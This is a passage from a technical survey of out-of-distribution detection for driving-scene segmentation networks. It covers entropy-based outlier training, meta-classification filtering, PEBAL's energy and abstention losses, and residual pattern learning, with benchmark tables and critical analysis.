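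Chan and colleagues divide the entropy by $\log 19$ to get an anomaly score between 0 and 1, then flag every pixel whose score reaches a threshold $t$. At $t=0.3$, a flagged pixel is at least as uncertain as an even split between 2.4 classes, and at $t=0.7$, between about 8. An even split between road and sidewalk scores 0.24, so a simple border between two classes stays just below the 0.3 threshold.

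Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, later gave a theoretical reason for using entropy. They define an anomaly as an observation of very low probability, so it has a high value of $-\log p(x,y)$ for an image $x$ with labels $y$. This value is the sum of $-\log p(y\mid x)$, how surprising the labels are given the image, and $-\log p(x)$, how surprising the image is. The expected value of the first term is the entropy, which a segmentation network already supplies for every pixel. The second term requires a model of how probable whole images are, which is hard to build. They argue that the second term matters less if images do not vary greatly in probability, but say this assumption needs further examination. The assumption is doubtful for this task, because a moose on the road makes an image improbable. The first term is also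 unreliable until outlier training has reduced the network's confident mistakes.

### The training run

The main experiments used a version of DeepLabv3+, a common segmentation network, that Nvidia had trained on Cityscapes. Chan and colleagues reduced COCO to 46,751 images that show no Cityscapes classes and measure at least 480 pixels on each side. They drew 297 of these at random in every epoch (one pass through the training data) and mixed them with all 2,975 Cityscapes training images. They trained for four epochs on random square crops of 480 pixels, with an outlier weight $\lambda$ of 0.9. Training therefore used at most 1,188 different COCO images, under 3% of those available.

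If the weights apply image by image, the outlier images' higher weight of 0.9 roughly offsets their smaller number, as there are about ten street scenes for each one. In each epoch, the outlier images have a total weight of 297 × 0.9, or about 267, and the street scenes have 2,975 × 0.1, or about 298.

Before using COCO, the team tried the void regions of Cityscapes as outliers. These regions contain objects that fit none of the training classes, and using them requires no second dataset. The retrained network got better at flagging void objects in Cityscapes but much worse on LostAndFound, where AP fell from 46% to 17%. Entropy rose on many ordinary pixels as well as on the obstacles. The team concluded that the void regions are too uniform and too specific to Cityscapes to represent unknown objects in general.

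### Detection results

The team tested on the 1,203 images of the original LostAndFound test split, where only the road and the obstacles count, and on the 30 validation images of Fishyscapes Static, which contain pasted objects. They compared entropy with several other scores, including Monte Carlo dropout and the Mahalanobis distance. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a pixel's internal features lie from those of the nearest known class. The table gives all figures as percentages, with mIoU measured on the Cityscapes validation images.

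| Network and anomaly score | LostAndFound AP | LostAndFound FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, top softmax probability | 27 | 32 | 17 | 21 | 90 |
| DeepLabv3+, Monte Carlo dropout | 55 | 21 | 26 | 23 | 88 |
| DeepLabv3+, Mahalanobis distance | 48 | 27 | 55 | 14 | 90 |
| DeepLabv3+, entropy | 46 | 35 | 28 | 18 | 90 |
| DeepLabv3+, entropy after outlier training | 76 | 9 | 81 | 5 | 89 |
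| DualGCN, entropy | 36 | 30 | 7 | 46 | 80 |
| DualGCN, entropy after outlier training | 51 | 12 | 38 | 21 | 76 |

Outlier training raised AP on LostAndFound by 30 points and lowered DeepLabv3+'s mIoU by about one point. The median score of an obstacle pixel rose from 0.29 to 0.59, and the median for a road pixel fell from 0.02 to 0.01. Running time stayed at 2.4 seconds per image in the team's test, compared with 33 seconds for Monte Carlo dropout and 73 for the Mahalanobis distance.

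DualGCN, a lighter and weaker network, gained half as much AP on LostAndFound as DeepLabv3+ and lost four points of mIoU. The team trained it for eleven epochs with an outlier weight of 0.25, and these settings may also have contributed to the larger loss. Still, not every network loses as little mIoU as DeepLabv3+.

The 76% somewhat overstates the network's performance because it is the highest AP reached during training, as measured on the LostAndFound test images. Chan and colleagues repeated the training eight times with different random samples of COCO images. AP averaged 72.6% on LostAndFound (standard deviation 4.3 points) and 73.5% on Fishyscapes Static (standard deviation 6.1 points). The gains over the network before this training, about 27 and 46 points, are far larger than this variation.

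Other groups obtained similar results on LostAndFound. In *Neural Network Meta Classifier*, Runtas and Petković (2024) repeated the training many times, and their best results were an AP of 75% on LostAndFound but only 64% on Fishyscapes Static. The result also holds when the children and bicycles are removed from LostAndFound. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues report an AP of 77.9% on this version, LostAndFound-NoKnown, and 76.0% on RoadObstacle21.

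Performance is much worse when the rest of the scene counts too, as it does in Fishyscapes LostAndFound. On that set's validation images, Tian and colleagues found that the method raised AP from 10.4% with plain entropy to 41.3%, but only lowered FPR95 from 40.3% to 37.7%. They observed high anomaly scores on trees and bushes, which the road-only test does not count because it ignores everything beside the road. They suggest that training for uncertainty on outliers can also make a network less certain about the known classes.

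### Which whole images help

These gains are surprising because Bevandić and colleagues found whole foreign images almost useless until they pasted patches into street scenes. The two teams used different anomaly scores, foreign images and test scenes. Neither ran both methods under the same conditions, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

An experiment by Runtas and Petković provides some evidence. Their version applies the outlier loss only to pixels labelled as outliers. They trained one network on COCO images in which at most 20% of pixels had that label, and another on images in which at least 80% did. The table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent.

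| Foreign images in training | LostAndFound | Fishyscapes Static |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 / 35 | 25 / 19 |
| All suitable COCO images | 75 / 15 | 64 / 17 |
| At most 20% outlier pixels | 78 / 9 | 73 / 12 |
| At least 80% outlier pixels | 48 / 13 | 25 / 31 |

Images filled with outlier pixels lowered FPR95 on LostAndFound, but they barely improved AP there and did not improve it on Fishyscapes Static. Runtas and Petković noticed that the more helpful images tend to show clearly separated objects with clear boundaries, and they used the share of outlier pixels as a rough proxy for this. Like pasted scenes, these images show a fairly small foreign object among other things, so surroundings may matter even without pasting. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the two groups of images probably also differ in the kinds of object they show.

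### Filtering the flagged regions

With a low threshold, the entropy score flags thousands of small patches of road. Chan and colleagues remove most of them with meta classification, in which a second model classifies the first model's predictions as right or wrong. *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Colling and colleagues, 2018) introduced the technique and applied it to ordinary classes in street scenes and to brain tumours in medical scans. It also showed that the softmax probabilities within a predicted region indicate fairly well how much of the region overlaps with a real object of that class.

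For unknown objects, the filter works on each connected component of flagged pixels. A program first computes 83 numbers that describe the component, all of them from the softmax output:

- the mean and variance of the entropy and of two related uncertainty measures, over the whole component and separately over its interior and its edge
- the average probability of each known class
- its size, its position in the image, and the ratio of its area to its boundary
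- the predicted classes of the pixels just outside it

A logistic regression then uses a learned weighted sum of these numbers to estimate the probability that the component is a false alarm. The program deletes components that the model classes as false alarms and leaves the others unchanged. The filter therefore cannot find objects that the entropy score missed, and it can delete real objects by mistake.

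Because the model is linear, the team could see which inputs mattered most. The component's average entropy ranked first after outlier training but seventh without it, when the probability of road ranked first.

At a threshold of 0.3, the filter cut false alarms from 8,068 to 290, or from nearly seven per image to about one in four images. The share of road pixels wrongly flagged fell from 0.30% to 0.06%. Missed objects rose from 191 to 308, so the filter discarded 117 objects that the network had found.

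In these counts, an object is found if the detector flags even one of its pixels, which is more lenient than the substantial overlap required by the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. The rule for false alarms is strict, since a single wrongly flagged pixel on the road counts as one. The team notes that most of the deleted components were small, so deleting everything below a minimum size might have achieved part of the same effect, but they did not test this.

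The filter also had an easier task than it would have on a new road. The team trained and tested it on the LostAndFound test images by leave-one-out cross-validation, classifying each component with a model fitted to all the others. Because LostAndFound consists of video sequences, the other components often include the same crate or patch of road a few frames earlier. The results do not show how well the filter would work on unfamiliar objects or road surfaces.

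### How much each step contributes

Chan and colleagues state that their method makes 52% fewer errors than the best baseline, 598 instead of 1,242. That baseline uses neither outlier training nor the filter. The team also ran the filter on the original network, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows each version at the threshold where it makes the fewest errors, except the last row, which uses the team's preferred threshold of 0.3. At 0.5, the full method makes 592 errors. The team ruled out thresholds below 0.3 because they damage the segmentation of known classes.

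| Version | Threshold | False alarms | Missed objects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| Outlier training only | 0.6 | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| Filter only | 0.3 | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Both steps | 0.3 | 290 | 308 | 598 |

Adding the filter to the original network removes 528 errors, or 82% of the total improvement of 644. Outlier training then removes another 116, a 16% reduction from the filtered baseline, whereas the two steps together reduce the original network's errors by 52%. If outlier training comes first, it removes 302 errors, or 47% of the improvement, and the filter then removes 342. The filter contributes more than half in either order, but the split varies because the two steps partly solve the same problem. A good filter makes a low threshold usable, and a low threshold finds many objects even without outlier training.

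At a threshold of 0.3, outlier training reduces false alarms from 412 to 290 but does not reduce missed objects. The filtered baseline misses 302 and the full method misses 308. However, the same threshold can be stricter for one network than for another, so it is more informative to compare the two at a similar number of false alarms. At a threshold of 0.4, the filtered baseline has 280 false alarms and misses 435 objects. The full method at 0.3 has 290 false alarms and misses 308 objects, 29% fewer. Outlier training therefore does help to find objects, though far less than the headline comparison suggests.

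The team also reports a 70% cut in missed objects, from 1,084 to 308, but this figure too depends on the choice of baseline. They describe the unfiltered network at a threshold of 0.6 as the best baseline, with an $F_1$ of 0.69, which is inconsistent with its error counts. The other reported scores imply that the test images contain roughly 1,660 objects, so a network with 1,084 misses and 158 false alarms has an $F_1$ of about 0.48. The unfiltered network has its highest $F_1$, 0.58, at a threshold of 0.5, where it misses 662 objects. The full method misses 53% fewer objects than that baseline.

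Runtas and Petković replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network that has 17,176 parameters instead of 76. At a threshold of 0.7, its AP for telling false alarms from real objects was 84%, compared with 68% for their reproduction of the logistic regression. The improvement was clearest for very small components. A better filter can do little to reduce total errors at this threshold, because in the original counts the outlier-trained network produces only 135 false alarms and misses 879 objects, and even a perfect filter would leave those misses. A stronger filter would be more useful at low thresholds, where the outlier-trained network finds more of the objects and produces thousands of false alarms.

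## PEBAL: energy margins and a learned abstention class

An entropy score rises wherever a network is uncertain between classes, which may happen on an ordinary bush as much as on a crate. Tian and colleagues designed PEBAL (pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning) to tell the two cases apart. PEBAL scores a pixel by the overall strength of the network's response to it. During training, it also adds a twentieth output, an abstention class that the network can use instead of the 19 known classes. The training images come from AnomalyMix, which pastes COCO objects into Cityscapes scenes.

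### Free energy and its margins

The free energy of a pixel with inlier logits $z_1,\dots,z_{19}$ is

$$E=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{19}e^{z_k}.$$

Large logits give a low energy. In the earlier example, a pixel with a logit of 6 for person and 0 for every other class has an energy of −6.04. If every logit falls by 5, the softmax probability of person stays at 96%, but the energy rises to −1.04. Free energy therefore reflects the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. It also stays low at borders between known classes. If road and sidewalk both have a logit of 12, the energy is about −12.7, slightly lower than if only one did.

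The negative of the energy exceeds the largest logit by at most log 19, or about 2.94. Without further training, energy is therefore little better than the largest logit as an anomaly score. On the Fishyscapes LostAndFound validation images, Tian and colleagues measured an AP of 16.1% for energy and 14.6% for the largest logit.

PEBAL trains the energy to be low on familiar pixels and high on pasted ones, with a squared loss for each:

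$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}=\max(0,\,E-m_{\text{in}})^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}=\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E)^2.$$

The margins are $m_{\text{in}}=-12$ and $m_{\text{out}}=-6$. A familiar pixel adds nothing to the loss once its energy is −12 or lower, and a pasted pixel adds nothing once its energy is −6 or higher. At an energy of −10, the loss is 4 for a familiar pixel and 16 for a pasted one. When both kinds of pixel meet their margins, the familiar pixel's summed exponentials are at least $e^6$ (about 403) times the pasted pixel's. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out of Distribution Detection* (Choi, 2023) traces this loss to an earlier outlier-exposure method for image classifiers.

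For a pasted pixel below its margin, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit $z_k$ is $2(m_{\text{out}}-E)\,q_k$, where $q_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the summed exponentials. A training step therefore mainly lowers the logit of the class the network wrongly predicts. On familiar pixels, the same shares determine how much each logit rises. The loss doesn't use the correct label, so it reinforces the network's current prediction even when that prediction is wrong, and PEBAL needs a second loss to distinguish the known classes.

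### The abstention loss

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, developed the second loss for image classifiers from a model of betting on horses. A gambler divides some money among $m$ horses and may keep part of it. Money on the winner comes back multiplied by a payoff $o$, money on the other horses is lost, and money kept back stays the same. In a classifier, the horses are the classes, the stakes are the softmax probabilities, and the money kept back is the probability of an extra abstention class. The loss for an image of class $y$ is

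$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\Big(p_y+\frac{p_{m+1}}{o}\Big).$$

The formula gives the probability of the correct class full weight and the probability of abstention a weight of $1/o$. When the abstention probability is zero, the formula is the ordinary classification loss.

Liu and colleagues proved that abstention is a real choice only if the payoff $o$ lies between 1 and the number of horses, $m$. A gambler who spreads the stake evenly over all the horses gets back $o/m$ times the stake whichever one wins, so if $o$ exceeds $m$, betting this way always beats keeping the money. If $o$ is below 1, even a bet on a certain winner returns less than the stake, so the gambler should never bet.

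The abstention output can show which images a classifier is likely to get wrong. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues cut the error rate from 6.12% to 2.19% by setting aside the tenth of the images with the highest abstention output. Setting aside the tenth with the lowest top softmax probability left an error rate of 2.89%. In a small artificial test with two overlapping clusters, the abstention output also rejected a third cluster that was absent from training much earlier than entropy did. On CIFAR-10 with a payoff below 6.3, however, the network learned to abstain on everything unless it had first trained for 100 epochs with the ordinary loss. PEBAL starts from an already trained segmentation network, which probably guards against the same failure.

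Tian and colleagues print this loss with logits in place of probabilities. Taken literally, their formula does not work. Logits can be negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. When the logits are positive, the network could lower the loss without limit just by making them all larger. *Deep Gamblers* uses softmax probabilities. So do Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LiON*, which applies the same loss to LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The probability form is therefore almost certainly the intended one. For a familiar pixel of class $y$ it reads

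$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{abs}}=-\log\Big(p_y+\frac{p_{20}}{a}\Big),\qquad a=E^2.$$

### A different penalty for every pixel

PEBAL's main change to *Deep Gamblers* is to replace the fixed payoff with a denominator $a$ computed from each pixel's free energy. Tian and colleagues call $a$ a penalty because a larger value makes abstention less useful. They argue that one value cannot suit every pixel of a street scene, where objects are near or distant and pixels lie at an object's centre or fringe. The penalty is 144 at the familiar margin of −12 and 36 at the outlier margin of −6.

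The table gives the loss at three energies for a pixel with a probability of 0.1 for its true class and 0.8 for abstention. The last column shows the loss after 0.4 of the probability moves from abstention to the true class.

| Free energy | Penalty | Loss with 0.1 true, 0.8 abstention | Loss with 0.5 true, 0.4 abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 144 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| −6 | 36 | 2.10 | 0.67 |
| −2 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.51 |

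Adding a constant to all 20 logits changes the energy but not the probabilities, so the same probabilities can occur at any of these energies. Without credit for abstention, the loss in the third column would be 2.30. At a penalty of 144, putting 80% of the probability on abstention lowers that loss by only 0.05, so the network has to find the right class to lower it much further. At a penalty of 4, abstention lowers the loss by 1.10, and moving probability to the true class reduces it less than half as much as it does at 144.

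The two losses reinforce each other. A familiar pixel with low energy has a high penalty for abstaining, so training pushes it towards its correct class. On a pasted pixel, training raises the energy, which lowers the penalty. A lower penalty also reduces the abstention loss, so minimising that loss raises the pixel's energy further.

Under Liu and colleagues' limits, with 19 classes, abstaining is never worthwhile at a penalty above 19, which corresponds to energies below −4.36. Both of PEBAL's margins lie in that range. At a penalty of 4, abstaining completely is the best choice if no class has more than a 25% chance of being right. At energies between −1 and 1, the penalty is below 1 and abstention counts for more than a correct answer. Because the penalty is the square of the energy, it grows again as the energy rises above zero, even though the pixel looks less familiar. The proof assumes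 a fixed penalty, but PEBAL's network can change the penalty by changing its logits, so these limits describe only the incentive at a given energy.

For pasted pixels, the form of the loss also matters. Tian and colleagues' definition allows the abstention class itself as the label $y$. The loss is then $-\log\big(p_{20}(1+1/a)\big)$, and putting all the probability on abstention is best at any penalty. Xu and colleagues instead add up the loss over every known class:

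$$-\sum_{k}\log\Big(p_k+\frac{p_{\text{abs}}}{a}\Big).$$

With 19 known classes and a fixed penalty, this version favours complete abstention if $a$ is below 19 and equal class probabilities if $a$ is above 19. At the outlier margin, $a$ is 36, so it would have the same target as entropy training.

### The full loss and the final score

PEBAL adds two small terms that apply to every pixel, familiar or pasted:

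$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\beta_1\,|E-E_{\text{neighbour}}|+\beta_2\,|E|,$$

with $\beta_1=5\times10^{-4}$ and $\beta_2=3\times10^{-6}$. The first compares a pixel with its horizontal and vertical neighbours, since a real object covers a connected area. A jump in energy from −12 to −6 between neighbours costs 0.003.

Tian and colleagues include the second term to keep anomalous pixels rare, but the formula appears to do the reverse. Familiar pixels have energies around −12 and anomalous ones lie closer to zero, so shrinking $|E|$ moves a pixel's energy towards the anomalous range. The effect is probably negligible, because even at an energy of −12 the term is only 0.000036.

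The total loss is the sum over all pixels of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{abs}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{in or out}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

where $\lambda$ is usually 0.1 and each pixel uses the energy loss that matches its label.

At test time, the anomaly score is the free energy of the 19 inlier logits, smoothed with a Gaussian filter. The score does not use the abstention output. *Deep Gamblers*, by contrast, uses that output directly as the rejection score, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a rule that accepts a prediction only if the top class probability times the payoff exceeds the abstention probability. If the true class in the example above is also the top class, this rule would accept the pixel at penalties of 144 and 36 and reject it at 4.

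Tian and colleagues use the energy as the final anomaly score because they think the abstention class may overfit to the objects in the training images. They expect energy to generalize better to new objects but to separate familiar from unfamiliar pixels less clearly, and the abstention loss is meant to sharpen that separation. The abstention class therefore affects the final score only through the effect of its training on the inlier logits. Their tables do not compare the finished detector's two outputs as anomaly scores, so they support this choice by argument rather than by a direct test.

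### Training and cost

Tian and colleagues used DeepLabv3+ with two backbones (the part of the network that turns an image into features). One was the Nvidia-trained WideResNet38 that Chan and colleagues had also used for entropy training, and the other was the smaller ResNet101. They froze everything except the final classification block, which they trained for 20 epochs in batches of 16 images.

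The final block has 1.3 million parameters, so PEBAL has fewer weights to store than entropy training, which adjusts 137.1 million. An epoch took about 12 minutes, compared with 26 for entropy training. PEBAL's total training time is not necessarily shorter, though, because twenty epochs at that speed take four hours, while the four epochs that Chan and colleagues used for entropy training would take less than two. At test time, PEBAL took 0.55 seconds per image on an Nvidia 3090 graphics card, compared with 0.85 for the entropy method.

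Freezing the rest of the network also limits the loss of accuracy on the known classes. With WideResNet38, mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 90.7% to 90.5%, and with ResNet101 from 80.3% to 79.6%. For the network trained for the LostAndFound test, it fell to 89.9%.

### What each part adds

The published paper tests PEBAL's components on the LostAndFound test images. The table below also includes two rows that appear only in Tian and colleagues' first version of the paper. One of these rows is for a model trained on whole COCO images, which allows a comparison with pasting that is missing from the published table.

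| Training | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra anomaly class, whole COCO images | 65.5 | 13.7 |
| Extra anomaly class, pasted objects | 69.0 | 8.0 |
| Energy margins only | 70.2 | 8.9 |
| Abstention with a fixed penalty | 72.7 | 3.8 |
| Abstention with a fixed penalty, and energy margins | 73.2 | 3.0 |
| Abstention with a penalty per pixel, and energy margins | 77.2 | 1.2 |
| The same with the smoothness and sparsity terms | 78.3 | 0.8 |

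Pasting raised AP by 3.5 points and cut FPR95 by more than a third. The effect is far smaller than Bevandić and colleagues found when they pasted patches into driving scenes, but LostAndFound is an easy test for this network. Without any outlier training, free energy already reached an AP of 66.4% there, slightly more than the network in the first row.

Comparing the fifth and sixth rows tests PEBAL's main idea most directly, since they differ only in the penalty. Letting the penalty vary from pixel to pixel raised AP by 4.0 points and cut FPR95 from 3.0% to 1.2%. The table doesn't show variation between runs, but when Chan and colleagues repeated entropy training with different COCO images, AP on the same test set had a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The gain in AP from the variable penalty could therefore be partly chance. The steady fall in FPR95 down the last four rows is better evidence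 that the parts work together.

The smoothness and sparsity terms added 1.1 points of AP. Lowering the energy weight $\lambda$ from the usual 0.1 to 0.01 added about as much, raising AP from 77.2% to 78.3%. Tian and colleagues report the final FPR95 as 0.81% in their table but 1.03% in their text.

The exact margins mattered little. With familiar margins from −12 down to −22 and outlier margins from −8 up to −2, AP stayed between 76.9% and 78.3% and FPR95 between 0.8% and 1.3%. The abstention penalty is 64 at an outlier margin of −8 and 4 at −2, on opposite sides of the limit of 19. Performance therefore seems to depend more on a clear gap between familiar and pasted pixels than on the exact penalty.

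Fixed margins may work less well on other data. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several energy losses on laser scans, using the same synthetic anomalies for each. A margin loss had an AP of 5.3% and an FPR95 of 20.7%, while the paper's proposed relative energy loss had an AP of 10.7% and an FPR95 of 9.6%.

### Results on Fishyscapes and Road Anomaly

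Fishyscapes and Road Anomaly are harder than LostAndFound because false alarms on houses, trees and parked cars also count. The table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent for both Fishyscapes validation sets and for Road Anomaly. The detector SynBoost reconstructs the image from the predicted classes and compares the result with the original. The fixed-penalty rows show results for Tian and colleagues' adaptation of *Deep Gamblers*.

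| Network and method | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Fishyscapes Static | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet38, energy without outlier training | 16.1 / 41.8 | 41.7 / 17.8 | 19.5 / 70.2 |
| WideResNet38, Mahalanobis distance | 56.6 / 11.2 | 27.4 / 11.7 | 14.4 / 81.1 |
| WideResNet38, entropy training | 41.3 / 37.7 | 72.9 / 13.6 | – |
| WideResNet38, SynBoost | 60.6 / 31.0 | 66.4 / 25.6 | 38.2 / 64.8 |
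| WideResNet38, abstention with a fixed penalty | 31.3 / 10.2 | 84.6 / 3.4 | 23.3 / 65.1 |
| WideResNet38, PEBAL | 58.8 / 4.8 | 92.1 / 1.5 | 45.1 / 44.6 |
| ResNet101, energy without outlier training | 25.8 / 32.3 | 31.7 / 37.3 | 24.4 / 63.4 |
| ResNet101, abstention with a fixed penalty | 39.8 / 12.4 | 67.7 / 15.4 | 31.5 / 48.8 |
| ResNet101, PEBAL | 59.8 / 6.5 | 82.7 / 6.8 | 62.4 / 28.3 |

PEBAL's advantage is clearest in FPR95. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, SynBoost has a slightly higher AP with WideResNet38, but it flags more than six times as many normal pixels as PEBAL at the threshold that catches 95% of the obstacles. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses no outliers, comes within about two points of PEBAL's AP on that set but does badly on the other two sets, so PEBAL performs more consistently across the three.

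The gains over abstention with a fixed penalty are much larger on Fishyscapes LostAndFound than on LostAndFound. AP rises from 31.3% to 58.8% with WideResNet38 and from 39.8% to 59.8% with ResNet101. PEBAL adds both the energy margins and the variable penalty, so these comparisons cannot show which matters more.

On the hidden Fishyscapes test images, PEBAL reached an AP of 44.2% and an FPR95 of 7.6% on LostAndFound, and 92.4% and 1.7% on Static. On LostAndFound, SynBoost had 43.2% and 15.8%. PEBAL scored lower on the hidden images than on the validation images, perhaps partly because Tian and colleagues used validation results to choose which training checkpoint to keep. At an FPR95 of 7.6%, only about 4% of the flagged pixels belong to an obstacle.

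A further weakness of the Static results is that the network had probably seen the backgrounds in training, without the pasted objects. Fishyscapes Static takes its backgrounds from the standard Cityscapes validation set, which covers Frankfurt, Lindau and Münster. Nvidia held out three unusual cities to validate its WideResNet38, which implies that the network trained on the standard three. In their supplement, Tian and colleagues repeated the test with another WideResNet38, trained on the standard split. PEBAL's AP on Static fell from 92.1% to 86.0%, and that of untrained energy fell from 41.7% to 19.2%. The second network also lacked some of Nvidia's other training techniques, so familiar backgrounds may not explain the whole drop. On the real obstacles of Fishyscapes LostAndFound, PEBAL's AP rose from 58.8% to 64.4%.

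On Road Anomaly, PEBAL reached an AP of 45.1% with a WideResNet38 backbone and 62.4% with ResNet101. ResNet101 is about ten points less accurate on the known classes, so better segmentation of those classes evidently does not guarantee better anomaly detection. The choice of training cities does not explain the gap, because the WideResNet38 network trained on the standard split reached 44.4%.

Even in the better result, the detector wrongly flags 28% of normal pixels when it catches 95% of anomalous ones. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that PEBAL is less effective on this set, citing its more diverse and realistic objects. Domain shift is another likely cause, since the photographs come from the web and PEBAL later also did badly on the varied road surfaces of RoadObstacle21.

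### Training on a single kind of object

A detector that learns what unknown objects look like should need to see many kinds of them. Tian and colleagues tested this by pasting objects from only a randomly chosen share of COCO's 80 classes. At 1% they used a single class, which in some runs was very unlikely to appear on a road, such as dining table, laptop or clock. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AP over six runs, then the mean FPR95 after the slash, all in per cent.

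| Share of COCO classes | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Fishyscapes Static |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53.6 ± 3.7 / 7.0 | 85.8 ± 1.0 / 3.1 |
| 5% | 52.2 ± 3.9 / 6.6 | 90.6 ± 1.8 / 1.9 |
| 10% | 55.1 ± 3.0 / 5.8 | 91.4 ± 1.3 / 1.6 |
| 25% | 55.5 ± 3.3 / 6.0 | 91.3 ± 1.9 / 1.8 |
| 50% | 56.7 ± 2.6 / 5.3 | 91.9 ± 0.7 / 1.6 |
| 75% | 57.9 ± 2.8 / 5.1 | 91.9 ± 0.6 / 1.6 |

Energy without outlier training had an AP of 16.1% on the LostAndFound part, and the full PEBAL had 58.8%. Training with a single outlier class therefore gave almost nine-tenths of the improvement. Reducing the number of outlier samples had similarly little effect. With all 80 classes but only 5% of the samples, AP was 54.3% on LostAndFound and 89.1% on Static.

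Tian and colleagues conclude that PEBAL does not need carefully chosen outliers. The result also means that the detector cannot have learned much about the range of objects that might appear on a road, because a collection of clocks does not show that range, so it must have learned something that a pasted clock and a real crate have in common.

Much of the improvement may come from the familiar pixels. Whatever objects are pasted, the training set still contains thousands of street scenes with all 19 known classes, and the energy loss pushes every familiar pixel towards −12. Without pasted objects, the final block could meet that target by raising its logits everywhere. Pasted objects of any kind prevent this, so the block has to raise its logits only for features typical of streets. A real crate would then get a high energy because it lacks those features, even if it looks nothing like a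 clock. The frozen backbone makes this more plausible because the final block can only recombine features learned from street scenes, which limits its ability to memorise one kind of object.

The detector may also have learned to recognize the marks of pasting, which it could learn from one object class about as well as from 80. The high scores on Static fit this explanation, because its test objects are pasted too. The obstacles in Fishyscapes LostAndFound are real, so an AP of 53.6% there shows that the detector responds to more than cut edges. It might still rely on a cue such as a compact shape with a sharp outline against smooth asphalt. This cue would work for boxes on a road but less well for a large animal at the roadside.

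The look of pasted objects may matter more than their variety. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, taking objects from 75% of COCO classes instead of one raised PEBAL's AP by about four points, whereas Zhang and colleagues' style alignment raised the AP of an energy score by about 18. The two experiments used different training methods, so the comparison is rough.

Xu and colleagues found something similar in laser scans. Their baseline made outliers by resizing objects already in the scene. This also changes the spacing of the laser points, and they warn that a network can learn to detect the spacing alone. Adding objects from a library of 3,135 categories raised AP only from 41.8% to 43.7%. However, the real outliers in that test were unusual types of vehicles, which resized cars may represent fairly well.

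Variety did help on Static, whose test objects are more varied and include aeroplanes, cows and sofas. AP rose by six points when the pasted objects came from 75% of the classes instead of one, far more than the variation between runs. Tian and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on Road Anomaly, where PEBAL is weakest and variety might help most.

If Tian and colleagues chose checkpoints for these runs as they did elsewhere, the single-class detectors also had some indirect help from real obstacles. They would have kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation images, which contain the same obstacles used for the reported scores. A stricter test would fix the number of epochs in advance. It would also include ordinary cars pasted into street scenes, as Bevandić and colleagues did, to check whether a detector trained only on clocks gives the cars a high energy.

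## Separate outlier modules and density estimates

Entropy training and PEBAL both change weights that the network also uses to tell roads, cars and people apart. In *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022) measured losses of 0.95 points of mIoU for entropy training and 1.27 for PEBAL on the Cityscapes test images. Tian and colleagues had found a loss of only 0.2 points for PEBAL, but on validation images that Nvidia's network had probably been trained on. Shoeb and colleagues measured a loss of 1.6 points in their own experiments with entropy training. They think better anomaly detection doesn't justify this loss, because a car encounters known objects far more often than unknown ones.

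A developer could avoid losing accuracy on the known classes by running two complete networks, the original for those classes and a retrained copy for anomalies, but this takes about twice the computation. Residual pattern learning (RPL) and the unknown estimation module (UEM) also preserve that accuracy, with less computation, by adding a module to a frozen network. DenseHybrid and balanced energy regularisation still retrain the network, but aim for better detection from the retraining.

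### RPL: a correction to frozen features

In DeepLabv3+, a middle block after the backbone combines information from surroundings of different widths, and a final head produces the 19 class logits. RPL adds a second middle block beside the first and trains only that one. The new block takes the backbone features $b$ and computes a correction $r(b)$, which the network adds to the features $f$ that the head normally receives. The head $h$ runs twice:

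$$z=h(f),\qquad z'=h\big(f+r(b)\big).$$

The method predicts the known classes from the original logits $z$, so mIoU does not change. The anomaly score is the free energy $E'$ of the corrected logits $z'$, smoothed with a Gaussian filter.

The training images are street scenes with pasted COCO objects. For normal and pasted pixels, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}=-\log p'_c+\big(H(p')-H(p)\big)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}=0.05\,\max(0,-E').$$

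Here $p$ and $p'$ are the softmax probabilities from the original and corrected logits, $H$ is their entropy, and $c$ is the class that the frozen network predicts. The module therefore learns to reproduce the frozen network's output on normal pixels, including its mistakes, and to raise the energy of pasted pixels to zero.

PEBAL's energy loss also sets a target for normal pixels. Liu and colleagues leave out this target because normal pixels are far more numerous and can dominate training. They also present having no margins to tune as an advantage, but the weight of 0.05 still matters. With an energy threshold of zero, the module falsely flagged about 4,400 pixels per Cityscapes validation image at that weight and 19,800 at a weight of 0.15. A likely reason is that both terms of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ depend only on softmax probabilities, so nothing in the loss directly keeps the energy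 of normal pixels low.

Liu and colleagues add a contrastive loss so that the detector keeps working when the surroundings change, for example from a city to a country road. An extra layer, which they discard after training, turns the module's features at each sampled pixel into a vector. For a vector $u$ from a street scene, a vector $v^+$ with the same label (normal or outlier) and vectors $v^-$ with the opposite label, the loss is

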